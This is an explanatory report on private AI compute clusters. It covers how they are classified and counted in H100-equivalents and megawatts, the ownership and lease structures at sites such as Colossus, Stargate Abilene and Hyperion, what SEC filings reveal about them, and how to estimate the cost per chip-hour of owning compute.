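# Private AI compute clusters: who owns them, what they cost, where they are and how they are counted

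## Private clusters, public clouds and the units used to count them

AI compute is the computing capacity of AI chips, which are processors designed for the matrix arithmetic of machine learning. The main families are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres and link them into clusters. Developers use the clusters for training, which produces a new model, and inference, which runs a finished model to answer requests. A company that needs AI compute can buy chips and build its own cluster, lease a cluster from another company, or rent chips on demand from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud.

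Outsiders can learn much more about some of these routes than others. A customer who rents chips from a large cloud provider must choose a cloud region, which is a group of linked data centres in one area, usually named after a nearby city, so providers publish lists of their regions. The owner of a private cluster has no such customers to inform. Unless a law, permit or contract requires disclosure, it can keep the cluster's location, number of chips and even existence secret.

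### Three kinds of provider

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) divides the large-scale providers of AI compute into scientific supercomputing facilities, private clusters and public clouds. Supercomputing facilities go back to the early 1960s. Governments typically pay for them, mainly for academic and military use, and most were not designed for AI training. Private clusters belong to for-profit companies, which use them for their own AI development or rent them to another company.

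Public clouds also belong to for-profit companies. Lehdonvirta and colleagues compare the word "public" here to its use in "public house", because the provider sells on demand and many customers share the machines. Providers range from hyperscalers, the largest data centre companies, to "neoclouds" such as CoreWeave, smaller firms that mainly rent out AI chips. Meta is a hyperscaler that builds on the same scale as Microsoft or Amazon, but it is not chiefly a cloud business, and Lehdonvirta's team give it as an example of a company with private clusters.

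The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses the same three categories. In *The geography of AI compute*, it measures public clouds first, partly because data on private clusters and government-funded facilities are often not publicly available. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), who compare countries in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, also note that public sources rarely give a complete inventory of company clusters or show how fully the owners use them. They therefore list documented facilities and do not present the result as a national total.

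Much of this hardware is in shared facilities partly because a cluster is expensive and earns a reasonable return only at high utilisation, meaning that its chips do useful work for most of the hours available. Many customers together can keep a cluster busy when a single firm could not. The biggest technology companies are an exception, since their own needs and those of their partners may be enough. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that even these companies may later open a private cluster to cloud customers, once newer chips arrive and internal demand for the old ones falls.

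### Where the categories blur

Google's chips can be hard to sort into these categories because its TPUs serve both Google DeepMind, its own AI laboratory, and Google Cloud customers. In March 2026 the chief financial officer of Alphabet, Google's parent company, put Cloud's share of the company's machine-learning compute that year at about half or just over half. Management decides the split, and outsiders cannot observe it. According to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai said in an October interview that DeepMind's frontier research has first claim on computing capacity, but he gave no figure.

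Some of the chips in Cloud's half are not for rent either. *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Pichai as saying that Google uses its chips mainly to serve its own models, even for most cloud customers. These customers buy answers from Gemini and may never use a TPU directly. Google has also begun to place TPUs in customers' data centres and at sites owned by others, and in the year before Pichai's October interview it leased short-term capacity to help some of its cloud customers. A listing of TPUs on offer in a region is therefore good evidence that some are there, but very weak evidence of how many Google has or what they are used for.

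The user of a private cluster can also change while its owner stays the same. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026, built a cluster in Tennessee called Colossus, now Colossus 1. In May, SpaceX agreed to let the rival developer Anthropic use all of it. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) puts its capacity at over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts, and adds that xAI's own work continues on a separate machine, Colossus 2. Colossus 1 is still a private cluster, because the public cannot rent time on it. But a table of chip owners would list it under SpaceX and a table of users would list it under Anthropic, so adding the two tables together would count it twice.

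It therefore helps to distinguish between the chip owner, the facility operator that runs the building, and the user whose work runs on the chips, since these can be three different companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes detailed open data on AI hardware, warns that the arrangement between developers and hyperscalers at a site is often secret, even when the site itself is well understood. It estimates chip use separately from ownership (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026).

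*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) classifies large AI clusters by owner. Its dataset labels a cluster "private" if a company owns it and "public" if a government body or university does. A mixed label covers joint ownership and company projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government. A Microsoft data centre full of rentable chips is therefore private in this dataset, though Lehdonvirta's team counts it as public cloud. The paper's estimate that the private share of computing performance was about 80% in 2025 includes the clouds, so it is not a measure of how much compute is in private clusters. "Company-owned compute" is a clearer name for that wider category. "Private cluster" can then be kept for linked AI chips that a company owns and does not offer on demand to the public, whether it uses them itself or leases them to another company.

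### What counts as one cluster

Anyone ranking clusters by size must first decide where one cluster ends and the next begins. Pilz and colleagues considered four definitions of a cluster: the AI chips in a single building, those on a single campus, those within a fixed distance such as two or five miles, and any system able to train a large model, however far apart its parts are.

The researchers chose to count by campus, largely because of the data available. Counting by building would split up machines whose chips sit in neighbouring buildings joined by fast links. Using a fixed distance requires exact locations, which they lacked for most entries. The last option comes closest to what matters for AI development, but it requires details of network design that public reports almost never contain. They also did not require proof of a fast internal network, because an owner can replace an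 inadequate one for roughly 10–20% of the cost of the whole cluster, so a site with enough chips could become a training machine fairly quickly.

It is not always clear whether chips are on a single campus. The researchers marked 20 entries as unclear and another eight as probably spread over several places, and left both groups out of their analysis. They also excluded some 30,000 Nvidia chips that the Chinese developer DeepSeek probably owns, because they could not tell whether the chips were all in one location. If the estimate is right, these chips exist but are left out because of how the dataset defines a cluster.

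Training across several sites is a bigger problem for the campus definition. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both trained large models on chips in more than one data centre campus, and Pilz and colleagues expect the practice to spread as single sites run short of electricity. In these cases, a count by campus still gets the total number of chips right but understates how many a developer can use to train one model. Correcting this would require data on the bandwidth between sites, which the dataset does not have.

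Epoch AI uses yet another definition in its data on AI data centres. One data centre can be a set of buildings with a shared hardware owner or facility operator, usually less than 10 kilometres apart. The buildings need not be networked together, so the unit is closer to a site than to a single machine. Two datasets can therefore differ on how many clusters a company has, or which is the biggest, even when they record the same chips.

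### Peak speed and the H100-equivalent

Chips differ so much in speed that a count of them means little. Analysts instead start from a chip's peak operations per second, the number of additions and multiplications it could perform each second if every circuit were busy. They take this figure from the manufacturer's data sheet and multiply it by the number of chips. For arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, the unit is usually abbreviated as FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second).

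Peak speed depends on the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Pilz and colleagues compare it to the choice between writing $15,228,349,053.84 and "$15 billion". The short form is less precise, but it takes less memory and is quicker to work with. AI developers mostly trained with 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, moved to 16-bit late in that decade and have since been moving to 8-bit. On many chips, halving the number of bits doubles the speed.

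Sparsity is a second trap in data sheets. Nvidia often quotes speeds for a mode in which the chip skips certain multiplications by zero, and these are twice the "dense" speeds that apply to most work. For the H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, the sparse 8-bit speed is 3.958 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the dense speed is 1.979 × 10¹⁵. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), calculated as a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed divided by that of the H100. One Google TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 H100e.

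Nvidia's Rubin GPU, a current product, makes a good worked example. Nvidia lists its dense 8-bit speed as 17.5 petaflops, or 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second:

17.5 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 8.8 H100e

At 16 bits, the same chip reaches only 4 petaflops. An H100 reaches about 1 petaflop at 16 bits, based on Pilz's estimate of 2.0 × 10²⁰ operations per second for Colossus in March 2025, when it held 200,000 chips of the H100 generation. A Rubin GPU is therefore worth about 4 H100e at 16 bits, less than half the earlier figure. Using the largest number in Nvidia's specifications, 50 petaflops, would wrongly give 25 H100e, because the 50-petaflop figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes sparsity.

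Nvidia describes a 100-megawatt installation with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, equivalent to roughly 354,000 H100e at 8 bits or 160,000 at 16 bits. Epoch AI says the choice of format makes no difference in most cases, because speed usually rises in proportion as the number of bits falls. That is true of the H100 but not of Rubin, whose designers put most of the extra speed into the small formats. Going from 16 bits to 8 more than quadruples Rubin's peak speed.

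Comparisons between countries can shift in the same way. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the United States leads China by 7.7 to 1 in H100e, which counts each system at the fastest number format it supports, but only by 4.8 to 1 in 16-bit operations. An H100e figure is ambiguous unless its number format is given. Epoch AI prefers 8 bits because it believes that leading laboratories now train in that format and that 8-bit inference is common. Pilz's team used 16 bits because it was following trends from 2019 onwards, and few developers trained in 8-bit at the start of that period.

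The word "chip" can also be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, and a GB200 NVL72 rack holds 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs. Epoch AI finds that when industry sources report 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips", they usually mean 50,000 GPUs. Reading the phrase as 50,000 superchips would double the estimate to 100,000 GPUs.

### Why peak speed is a poor guide to inference

Peak speed is most useful for judging how well a cluster could train models, but it is only a proxy, because slow links between chips and immature software lower the speed that a training run achieves. It can be a very poor proxy for inference. To generate text, a chip has to read a model's parameters from memory repeatedly, and much of this work is limited by how fast data can leave the memory, which leaves the arithmetic circuits partly idle.

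The H20 is the clearest example of a chip whose usefulness for inference is understated by a count in H100 equivalents (H100e). IFP, a US policy institute, describes it as a downgraded chip of the H100's generation that Nvidia designed to stay within American export limits. It has about one-seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed, so 70,000 H20s count as only some 10,000 H100e. But its memory is fast, and Pilz and colleagues report that it performs about as well as an H100 on certain inference workloads. For a company that mainly serves a chatbot, those 70,000 chips could be as useful as several times that number of H100e. The same researchers recommend comparing memory bandwidth, in bytes per second, for inference.

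The gap also appears in the world's total stock of chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that capacity for running AI agents (agentic inference) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

### IT power and PUE

Electrical power is a second way to measure a cluster, and often an easier one, because power equipment is bulky and usually needs permits. But a figure in megawatts can refer to several things. Epoch AI separates four levels, each including the one before: the GPUs alone, the servers that hold them, all the computing equipment including network switches, and the whole facility with its cooling, lighting and conversion losses. IT power is the third level, the power that all the computing equipment can draw.

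Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total energy use divided by the energy use of its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that no energy went to cooling or other overhead. PUE is usually averaged over a period. To work out how much capacity a site needs on its hottest day, Epoch AI instead uses a "peak PUE", the ratio of total power capacity to IT power capacity. It assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators unless it has better evidence.

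The estimate for Colossus in March 2025 illustrates the steps. Its 200,000 chips had a rated maximum of 700 watts each, or 140 megawatts in all. Pilz and colleagues multiply this by 2.03 to cover processors, switches and storage, which gives an IT power of 284 megawatts, and then by a PUE of 1.10, for a facility total of about 313 megawatts. The 2.03 multiplier is itself an estimate. Epoch AI now uses 1.82 for its data on GPU clusters, which would lower the facility total to about 280 megawatts.

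Company announcements seldom specify what their power figures cover. Some of the figures Pilz's team collected from owners may cover only computing equipment, while others include cooling. All of them describe capacity, and actual consumption is lower. Epoch AI estimates that the sites it covers use 60–80% of their capacity on average.

Sites can also rank differently by power and by computing speed. Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, is the largest that Epoch AI knows of by IT power, with 1,037 megawatts and 818,000 H100e. Colossus 2 draws less power, 946 megawatts, but is the largest by computing capacity, at 1,112,000 H100e, because its chips do more arithmetic per watt.

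## What contracts and filings show about who owns and uses a cluster

A large AI site needs land, buildings, electricity, chips, staff to run it, funding and a user. One company may provide everything, but usually several are involved. Most of what outsiders know about who does what comes from company announcements and filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. The most detailed filing is often the S-1, the registration statement a company files before it first sells shares to the public. SpaceX and Anthropic both filed one in 2026, so readers can compare their accounts of the same contract.

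### What each role lets its holder decide

The owner of the land and buildings decides who may occupy a site once the current lease ends. The chip owner can sell the chips, move them or pledge them to a lender, and chooses the next customer when a rental contract ends. The operator controls physical access to the machines. Both the operator and the power supplier can switch them off. The user decides what work runs on the chips while its contract lasts. Lenders and outside investors have little day-to-day control, though they may gain rights over the chips or buildings if a borrower stops paying.

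If demand for AI falls, whoever has promised fixed payments bears most of the loss. That may be a user who must pay for idle chips, an owner who borrowed to buy chips and whose customers can leave, or a guarantor with no other role at the site. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, reports that Google guarantees $44 billion of rent on buildings it will not own.

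Companies with shares on a US exchange must tell investors about their most important contracts, whether they are landlord or tenant. Privately held companies usually don't have to.

Datasets have to assign each chip to a single company. Epoch AI credits chips to the company it judges to control them, without strict legal criteria, and credits rented chips to the cloud company rather than the laboratory renting them. This works for counting compute, but Epoch AI advises against using the figures to work out what a company owns in the financial sense.

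The table shows who holds each role at four large sites.

| Site | Land and buildings | Power supply | Chips | Operator | User | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 and 2 | SpaceX, with possible co-owners | Local utility and on-site gas turbines | SpaceX, some through a lease | SpaceX | SpaceX, Anthropic and probably Google | SpaceX, its lenders and Valor Equity |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Local utility | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic, solely or mainly | Amazon |
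| Stargate Abilene | Lancium (land); joint venture of Crusoe and investors (buildings) | Grid and on-site gas plant | Oracle | Crusoe (buildings); Oracle (chips) | OpenAI | Joint venture and its lenders (buildings); Oracle (chips) |
| Hyperion | Joint venture: Blue Owl funds 80%, Meta 20% | Entergy, partly from a new gas plant | Meta, outside the joint venture | Meta | Meta | Blue Owl funds, bond investors and Meta |

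### Colossus: an owner that became a landlord

Colossus used to be the simplest of these cases because, before SpaceX bought xAI, the company was the only major standalone AI developer that owned most of the compute it used, according to Epoch AI. Even then, outside investors or developers had a share in some of its data centres. Ben's Bites' *SpaceX debt grew from $14B in 2024 to $23B in 2025*, a summary of reporting by The Information, mentions a $4.5 billion deal to lease chips and other equipment for xAI from the investment firm Valor Equity.

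After the rental to Anthropic, SpaceX was no longer the only user of the clusters it owned. SpaceX described in its S-1 (reproduced in part in Willison, 2026) training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2 while selling capacity at both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 to Anthropic. The two companies therefore share Colossus 2, although the first announcement in May covered only Colossus 1. In its final prospectus in June, SpaceX put Anthropic's capacity at about 325,000 GPUs. If the earlier figure of "over 220,000" for Colossus 1 was close to exact, roughly 105,000 of these are at Colossus 2.

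SpaceX has a second large tenant, Google, which will pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to a company disclosure quoted in the robonomics blog post *SpaceX*. The blog infers that the chips Google is renting are in Colossus 2. By the third quarter, SpaceX's AI revenue had nearly tripled to $7.6 billion, and *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists computing leases among the causes.

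*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. In June the price of Anthropic's share was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but after the first three months either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. SpaceX could therefore take back the machines for its own models within months, which an ordinary long lease would not allow.

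Anthropic's October filing shows that the companies had since enlarged the deal to as much as $120.5 billion. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. The 90-day clause remains, but neither company can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. After that, SpaceX carries most of the risk of a fall in demand, because Anthropic can end the deal. SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily find other customers or use the chips itself, given the shortage of compute. That is reasonable for 2026 but less convincing for a downturn, when other customers might be leaving too.

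### New Carlisle: one landlord and one presumed tenant

Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, is part of Project Rainier, under which Amazon supplies Anthropic with data centres full of Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon owns and runs both the site and the chips. Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is the sole or predominant user because, according to many press reports, Amazon built the campus for Anthropic. At least one industry analyst also links a second large Amazon site, in Mississippi, to Anthropic. Epoch AI considers exclusive use by Anthropic likely there, but less obvious than at New Carlisle.

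Securities filings show only a little about who uses a particular cluster. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the agreement and fails to fix the breach. This is strong evidence of a long relationship, but the sum covers Amazon as a supplier and cannot be divided by site, so it does not show how many of New Carlisle's chips Anthropic has reserved.

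Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to Anthropic, but they are also its competitors, investors and customers. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", a risk that a cluster's owner does not face. They may also learn about Anthropic's plans from what it orders.

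A cluster's user can also be hard to define. Amazon sells its cloud customers access to Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic pays for the compute used to serve them, though it may not be able to move those chips to research. Epoch AI counts the chips as Anthropic's because Anthropic pays for the compute and books the revenue. Epoch treated OpenAI differently because OpenAI did not pay for the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models and received only a fifth of the revenue before 2026.

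### Abilene: a chain of companies

Stargate is a programme of very large data centres for OpenAI. Its first site is in Abilene, Texas, on a campus developed by Lancium, an energy and infrastructure company. Crusoe, which builds and runs AI data centres, put up the buildings through a joint venture with Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, and Primary Digital Infrastructure. Oracle leases the buildings, installs Nvidia chips in them and sells the computing to OpenAI.

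The joint venture's lenders depend on Oracle's rent, and Oracle depends on OpenAI's fees to cover both the rent and the chips. If OpenAI left, Oracle would still owe rent on the building and would have to find another customer for the hardware. OpenAI's access also depends on Oracle keeping its lease.

Because of this chain, lists of owners put the site's chips under Oracle and lists of users put them under OpenAI. Colossus 1 is also listed under different names for its owner and user. A property database may mention only Crusoe. When the joint venture's partners announced the first phase in October 2024, they did not name Oracle and described the tenant only as a Fortune 100 company.

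### Hyperion: a campus that Meta leases back

Hyperion is the data centre that Meta is building in Louisiana for its own AI work. In October 2025 Meta moved the project into a joint venture in which funds managed by Blue Owl hold 80% and Meta holds 20%. Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025) puts the development cost at about $27 billion, which covers the buildings and long-lived equipment for power, cooling and connections, but not the chips. The outside investors therefore own most of the campus but not the computing hardware inside it. Meta manages the construction and the property.

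Verdict reports that Blue Owl contributed about $7 billion in cash to the venture, and that Meta received a one-time payment of $3 billion from it. Much of the remaining money came from bonds. Meta names the bond investor PIMCO among the buyers, and Fortune (2025) reports that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them. A company called Beignet issued the bonds. According to findvalue23, in *Study*, a personal investing blog, Beignet will own another company, Laidley, which will own the finished campus.

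Meta will rent the whole campus for an initial term of four years, with options to extend. Bisnow, a property news outlet, notes that leases for sites of this size normally last at least ten years. Long-term bonds are riskier when the tenant can leave after four years, so Meta added a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta ends a lease or declines to renew it, and certain conditions are met, it must make a payment, up to a cap, to cover part of the fall in the campus's value by that time.

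findvalue23 gives more detail, including five lease periods of four years each from June 2029. The blog also reports that Meta must start paying rent even if construction runs late, in return for later credits, and must cover costs above 105% of the budget. It describes Meta as committed to all five periods, which goes too far, because Meta's own statement makes the later ones optional. If the rest is right, Meta carries most of the construction risk and a good part of the risk that the campus loses value.

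According to the blog, the periods are short because credit-rating agencies would otherwise treat the lease as debt. Meta does not include the venture on its balance sheet. Its auditor, EY, called this treatment a "key audit matter", according to gmt8press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026). The term means that the matter required difficult judgement, not that EY found an error. A company's balance sheet can therefore leave out a campus that it designed, manages and will fill with its own chips.

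### Take-or-pay contracts and dedicated leases

Cloud companies also rent out chips on long reservations, often under "take-or-pay" terms, which means the customer pays for a set amount of capacity for several years whether or not it uses it. According to the prospectus for its 2025 share sale, the neocloud CoreWeave earned 96% of its 2024 revenue from such contracts, generally at fixed prices, and 62% of its revenue came from Microsoft. CoreWeave can use these contracts to borrow money for the chips, because lenders can see who has promised to pay.

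Anthropic's filings show that its agreements with Google and Amazon set a minimum spend and include a "true-up", a final payment that covers any shortfall. Sean gives the minimum for Google as $121.3 billion from April 2026 to July 2033. If Anthropic bought only $100 billion of computing in that time, it would owe Google the other $21.3 billion. The minimum for Microsoft is $44.9 billion, but Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has failed to deliver.

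EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) takes its total from an amendment that Anthropic filed on 10 November. The total covers purchases and leases, mostly for computing and the infrastructure behind it, and $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Chief executive Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring, and that it therefore plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its expectations.

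Some of the $900.9 billion is less firm than the minimum commitments to Google and Amazon. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, found that about $213.8 billion (24%) of an earlier total of $895.4 billion could be terminated or was subject to conditions, such as the supplier securing finance, a building or a regulator's approval. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the neocloud Lambda lapses if Lambda does not obtain a lease on its facility. Treating the total as chips on order would therefore overstate what Anthropic is sure to get.

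A long lease on a whole site gives the tenant much of what an owner has. No other customer can use the machines, the landlord may design the site around the tenant's needs, and the tenant can move the chips between training and inference as it likes. A count of the computing a laboratory can direct should include such a site for the length of the contract.

However, the tenant does not hold title, so it cannot sell the chips or borrow against them, and it may have to give them up when the lease ends. It also depends on the landlord's finances. Anthropic warns its investors that if suppliers cannot borrow, capacity may arrive late, cost more or never appear. An owner bears the risk that demand falls and the risk that newer chips make its own nearly worthless. Under a take-or-pay lease, the tenant bears the demand risk until the contract ends, and the landlord generally bears the risk of obsolescence,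 unless the tenant has guaranteed the value, as Meta did at Hyperion.

SpaceX's revenue policy, as Cape Fear Advisors quote it, describes cloud contracts that typically last three years but that either party can end on 90 days' notice. The notice period is a better guide to how long a laboratory can count on the chips than a headline such as "$120.5 billion through 2029", which leaves it out.

### How far laboratories have moved towards ownership

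At the start of 2026 Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of the compute they used. Both were reportedly interested in investing in their own, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs that year. By late 2026 Anthropic had gained much more control over its infrastructure, but its filings show that it did so mainly through leases.

*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and, by 30 June, had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Much of the change comes from a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the chips directly instead of buying a finished cloud service. Anthropic commits to the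 building first and to most of the chips later, when it has a clearer idea of its needs. The first such facility opened in 2026, and Anthropic names Fluidstack as one of the companies that develop and operate data centres for it.

Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, is a large supplier of these leased chips and also finances Anthropic's use of them. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, in place of Anthropic's quarterly payments on the chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter, and Anthropic cannot draw them as cash.

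Other sites involve more parties. In August 2026 Anthropic announced Theseus Infrastructure, which will develop data centres for Anthropic alone. Dina reports that GIC, Singapore's state investor, and funds managed by Macquarie will own Theseus, and that Anthropic will pay rent. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a separate financing vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion.

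Anthropic's longest commitments are for electricity and data centres. Global Data Center Hub reports that some of these contracts last 20 years, while its chip leases from Broadcom last five. Some planned sites will burn natural gas on site, and Anthropic will pay the actual cost of the fuel. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data centre company's contract to buy power. As a tenant, Anthropic therefore bears much of an owner's risk, even though other companies hold the title.

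OpenAI still rented its compute in 2026, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. It has moved towards ownership by designing chips. In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced a plan to deploy 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed processors by the end of 2029, in OpenAI's own facilities and those of its partners. But OpenAI may not own these processors, since a financing company could buy them and lease them back, as has happened with TPUs.

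Large technology companies that own clusters also rent computing capacity to or from others. SpaceX built capacity for its own use and then began renting it out. Meta owns huge clusters but has also signed deals to rent more capacity from Google and CoreWeave, as Epoch AI reports.

### What filings leave out

Filings give much more detail about money than about hardware. SpaceX's prospectus gave one GPU total for Anthropic across two sites, so readers have to work out the split by subtraction. Companies may also redact commercial details that they regard as confidential and not material to investors. Rijo found that the redactions in the contracts attached to Anthropic's S-1 included the price of each group of chips and the units of capacity in the Amazon agreement. With these, an analyst could have estimated the number of chips from the dollar amounts quite accurately.

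Tenants' names are often missing too. SpaceX's third-quarter report attributes 34.5% of revenue, about $5 billion, to "Customer B". Bloomberg has reported that this is Anthropic, and the amounts are consistent with that, but SpaceX's report does not mention Anthropic. SpaceX also left the contracts out of its filings. US rules let a company withhold contracts made in the ordinary course of business unless it is "substantially dependent" on them. SpaceX argued to the SEC, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, that it could not be substantially dependent on a customer who could leave on 90 days' notice.

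Nvidia's annual report also leaves out the name of a company that uses its chips. It describes "one AI research and deployment company" that accounted for a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting from its customers. Epoch AI concludes that this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in the same words.

Some names missing from one company's documents appear in the other's. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with the other companies' filings for 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts. Both sides named the relationship in four cases, only Anthropic did in eight, only the other company did in four, and neither did in two. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, for example, but its prospectus does not mention Akamai.

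Some deals do not appear in SEC filings. Cape Fear Advisors found that, as of July 2026, CoreWeave had disclosed a multi-year agreement with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release but not in any of its securities filings. The announcement of Theseus gave no locations, power capacity, budget or timetable.

Privately held companies can disclose as little as they like until they prepare to sell shares to the public. Before Anthropic published its S-1 in October 2026, outsiders could not tell whether the sums in AI laboratories' compute announcements were minimum payments or upper limits (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). The S-1 shows which they were for several of Anthropic's largest contracts.

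## What it costs to own a cluster or rent one

Anthropic discloses the total value of its contracts in its filings but redacts the price of each group of chips. Outsiders who want to compare owning with renting have to estimate the cost from other evidence. The usual unit is the chip-hour, one AI chip available for one hour. Cloud companies quote rents per chip-hour, and analysts can convert an owner's spending into the same unit.

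### The formula for an owned chip-hour

An owner buys computing equipment and a building to put it in, then pays for electricity, repairs and staff. It also pays for finance, either as interest to lenders or as the return its investors could have earned elsewhere. The cost of a chip-hour is one year of these costs for one chip, divided by the hours in which the chip does useful work:

cost per useful chip-hour = (equipment + facility + repairs and staff + power) ÷ (8,760 × utilisation)

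A chip that is busy for half of the 8,760 hours in a year costs twice as much per useful hour as one that is always busy. An owner that keeps its chips in someone else's building pays a hosting fee instead of the facility cost.

Equipment and buildings last for more than a year, so the formula needs a yearly charge for each. The calculation is the same as for a mortgage:

yearly charge = price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

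Here r is the yearly cost of finance and n is the useful life in years. At 9%, every $1,000 of equipment costs $257 a year over five years or $395 a year over three.

Commercial models include more items. The *AI Cloud TCO Model*, which the chip research firm SemiAnalysis sells to cloud companies and their investors, covers tax, sales costs and the chips' value once the owner has finished with them.

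### A gigawatt of GB200-class chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre estimates puts the capital cost of a large AI site at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of this, and the building, land and utility works for the other $12 billion. The cost per gigawatt of total facility power is lower, about $30 billion, because some of that power goes to cooling and other overhead. If a company announces a one-gigawatt site without saying which measure it is using, estimates of the site's cost can differ by about $8 billion.

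Each GPU in Nvidia's GB200 generation is rated at about 1.2 kilowatts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.74 to include the rest of the server and the network, which gives about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per chip. One gigawatt of IT power therefore supports about 479,000 chips. The equipment costs about $54,000 per chip, and the facility costs about $25,000 per chip.

Contracts provide some of the other inputs. Anthropic's chip leases from Broadcom last five years and its longest power and data centre contracts last 20, so these are reasonable lifetimes for the chips and the data centre. Broadcom's notes carry 9% interest, which is a reasonable cost of finance. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses 3% of the purchase price a year for repairs. The remaining inputs are rougher assumptions: another 2% for staff and insurance, electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a PUE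 of 1.2, and no resale value.

| Cost per chip-hour at full utilisation | Five-year chip life | Three-year chip life |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment, with finance | $1.58 | $2.44 |
| Facility, with finance | $0.31 | $0.31 |
| Repairs and staff | $0.31 | $0.31 |
| Power | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Total | $2.40 | $3.26 |

Electricity makes up only about 8% of the five-year cost, though it gets a lot of attention because it is hard to obtain. Doubling its price would add 20 cents to the cost of a chip-hour, while shortening the chips' life from five years to three would add 86 cents.

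Epoch AI applies the same cost per watt to every site, whatever chips it contains, because the price of AI chips per watt has barely changed. It warns that real costs vary a lot with the hardware, the negotiated price, local wages and tax breaks. The figure is probably least reliable for Google and Amazon, which design their own chips and do not pay Nvidia's prices for them.

### Estimating hardware cost from a chip count

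Pilz and colleagues start from the number of chips instead of the power supply. They use the owner's published hardware cost if there is one. Otherwise they take the latest known price of the chip from before the cluster opened and apply three factors:

hardware cost = chip price × number of chips × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

The first factor, 1.64, converts the price of the chips into the price of complete servers. It is roughly the average for three older Nvidia chips, the P100, V100 and A100, whose servers cost 1.54 to 1.69 times as much as the chips in them. The second, 1.23, adds the network between servers, which an earlier study put at 19% of the final hardware cost (1 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 1.23). The third, 0.85, applies a 15% discount for bulk buyers. Together they multiply the chip price by about 1.71. The result leaves out the building, electricity and maintenance.

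The researchers give a 90% confidence interval of half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about 3.2, either way. They put the hardware of xAI's Colossus at $7 billion in March 2025, so that interval would run from about $2.2 billion to $22 billion.

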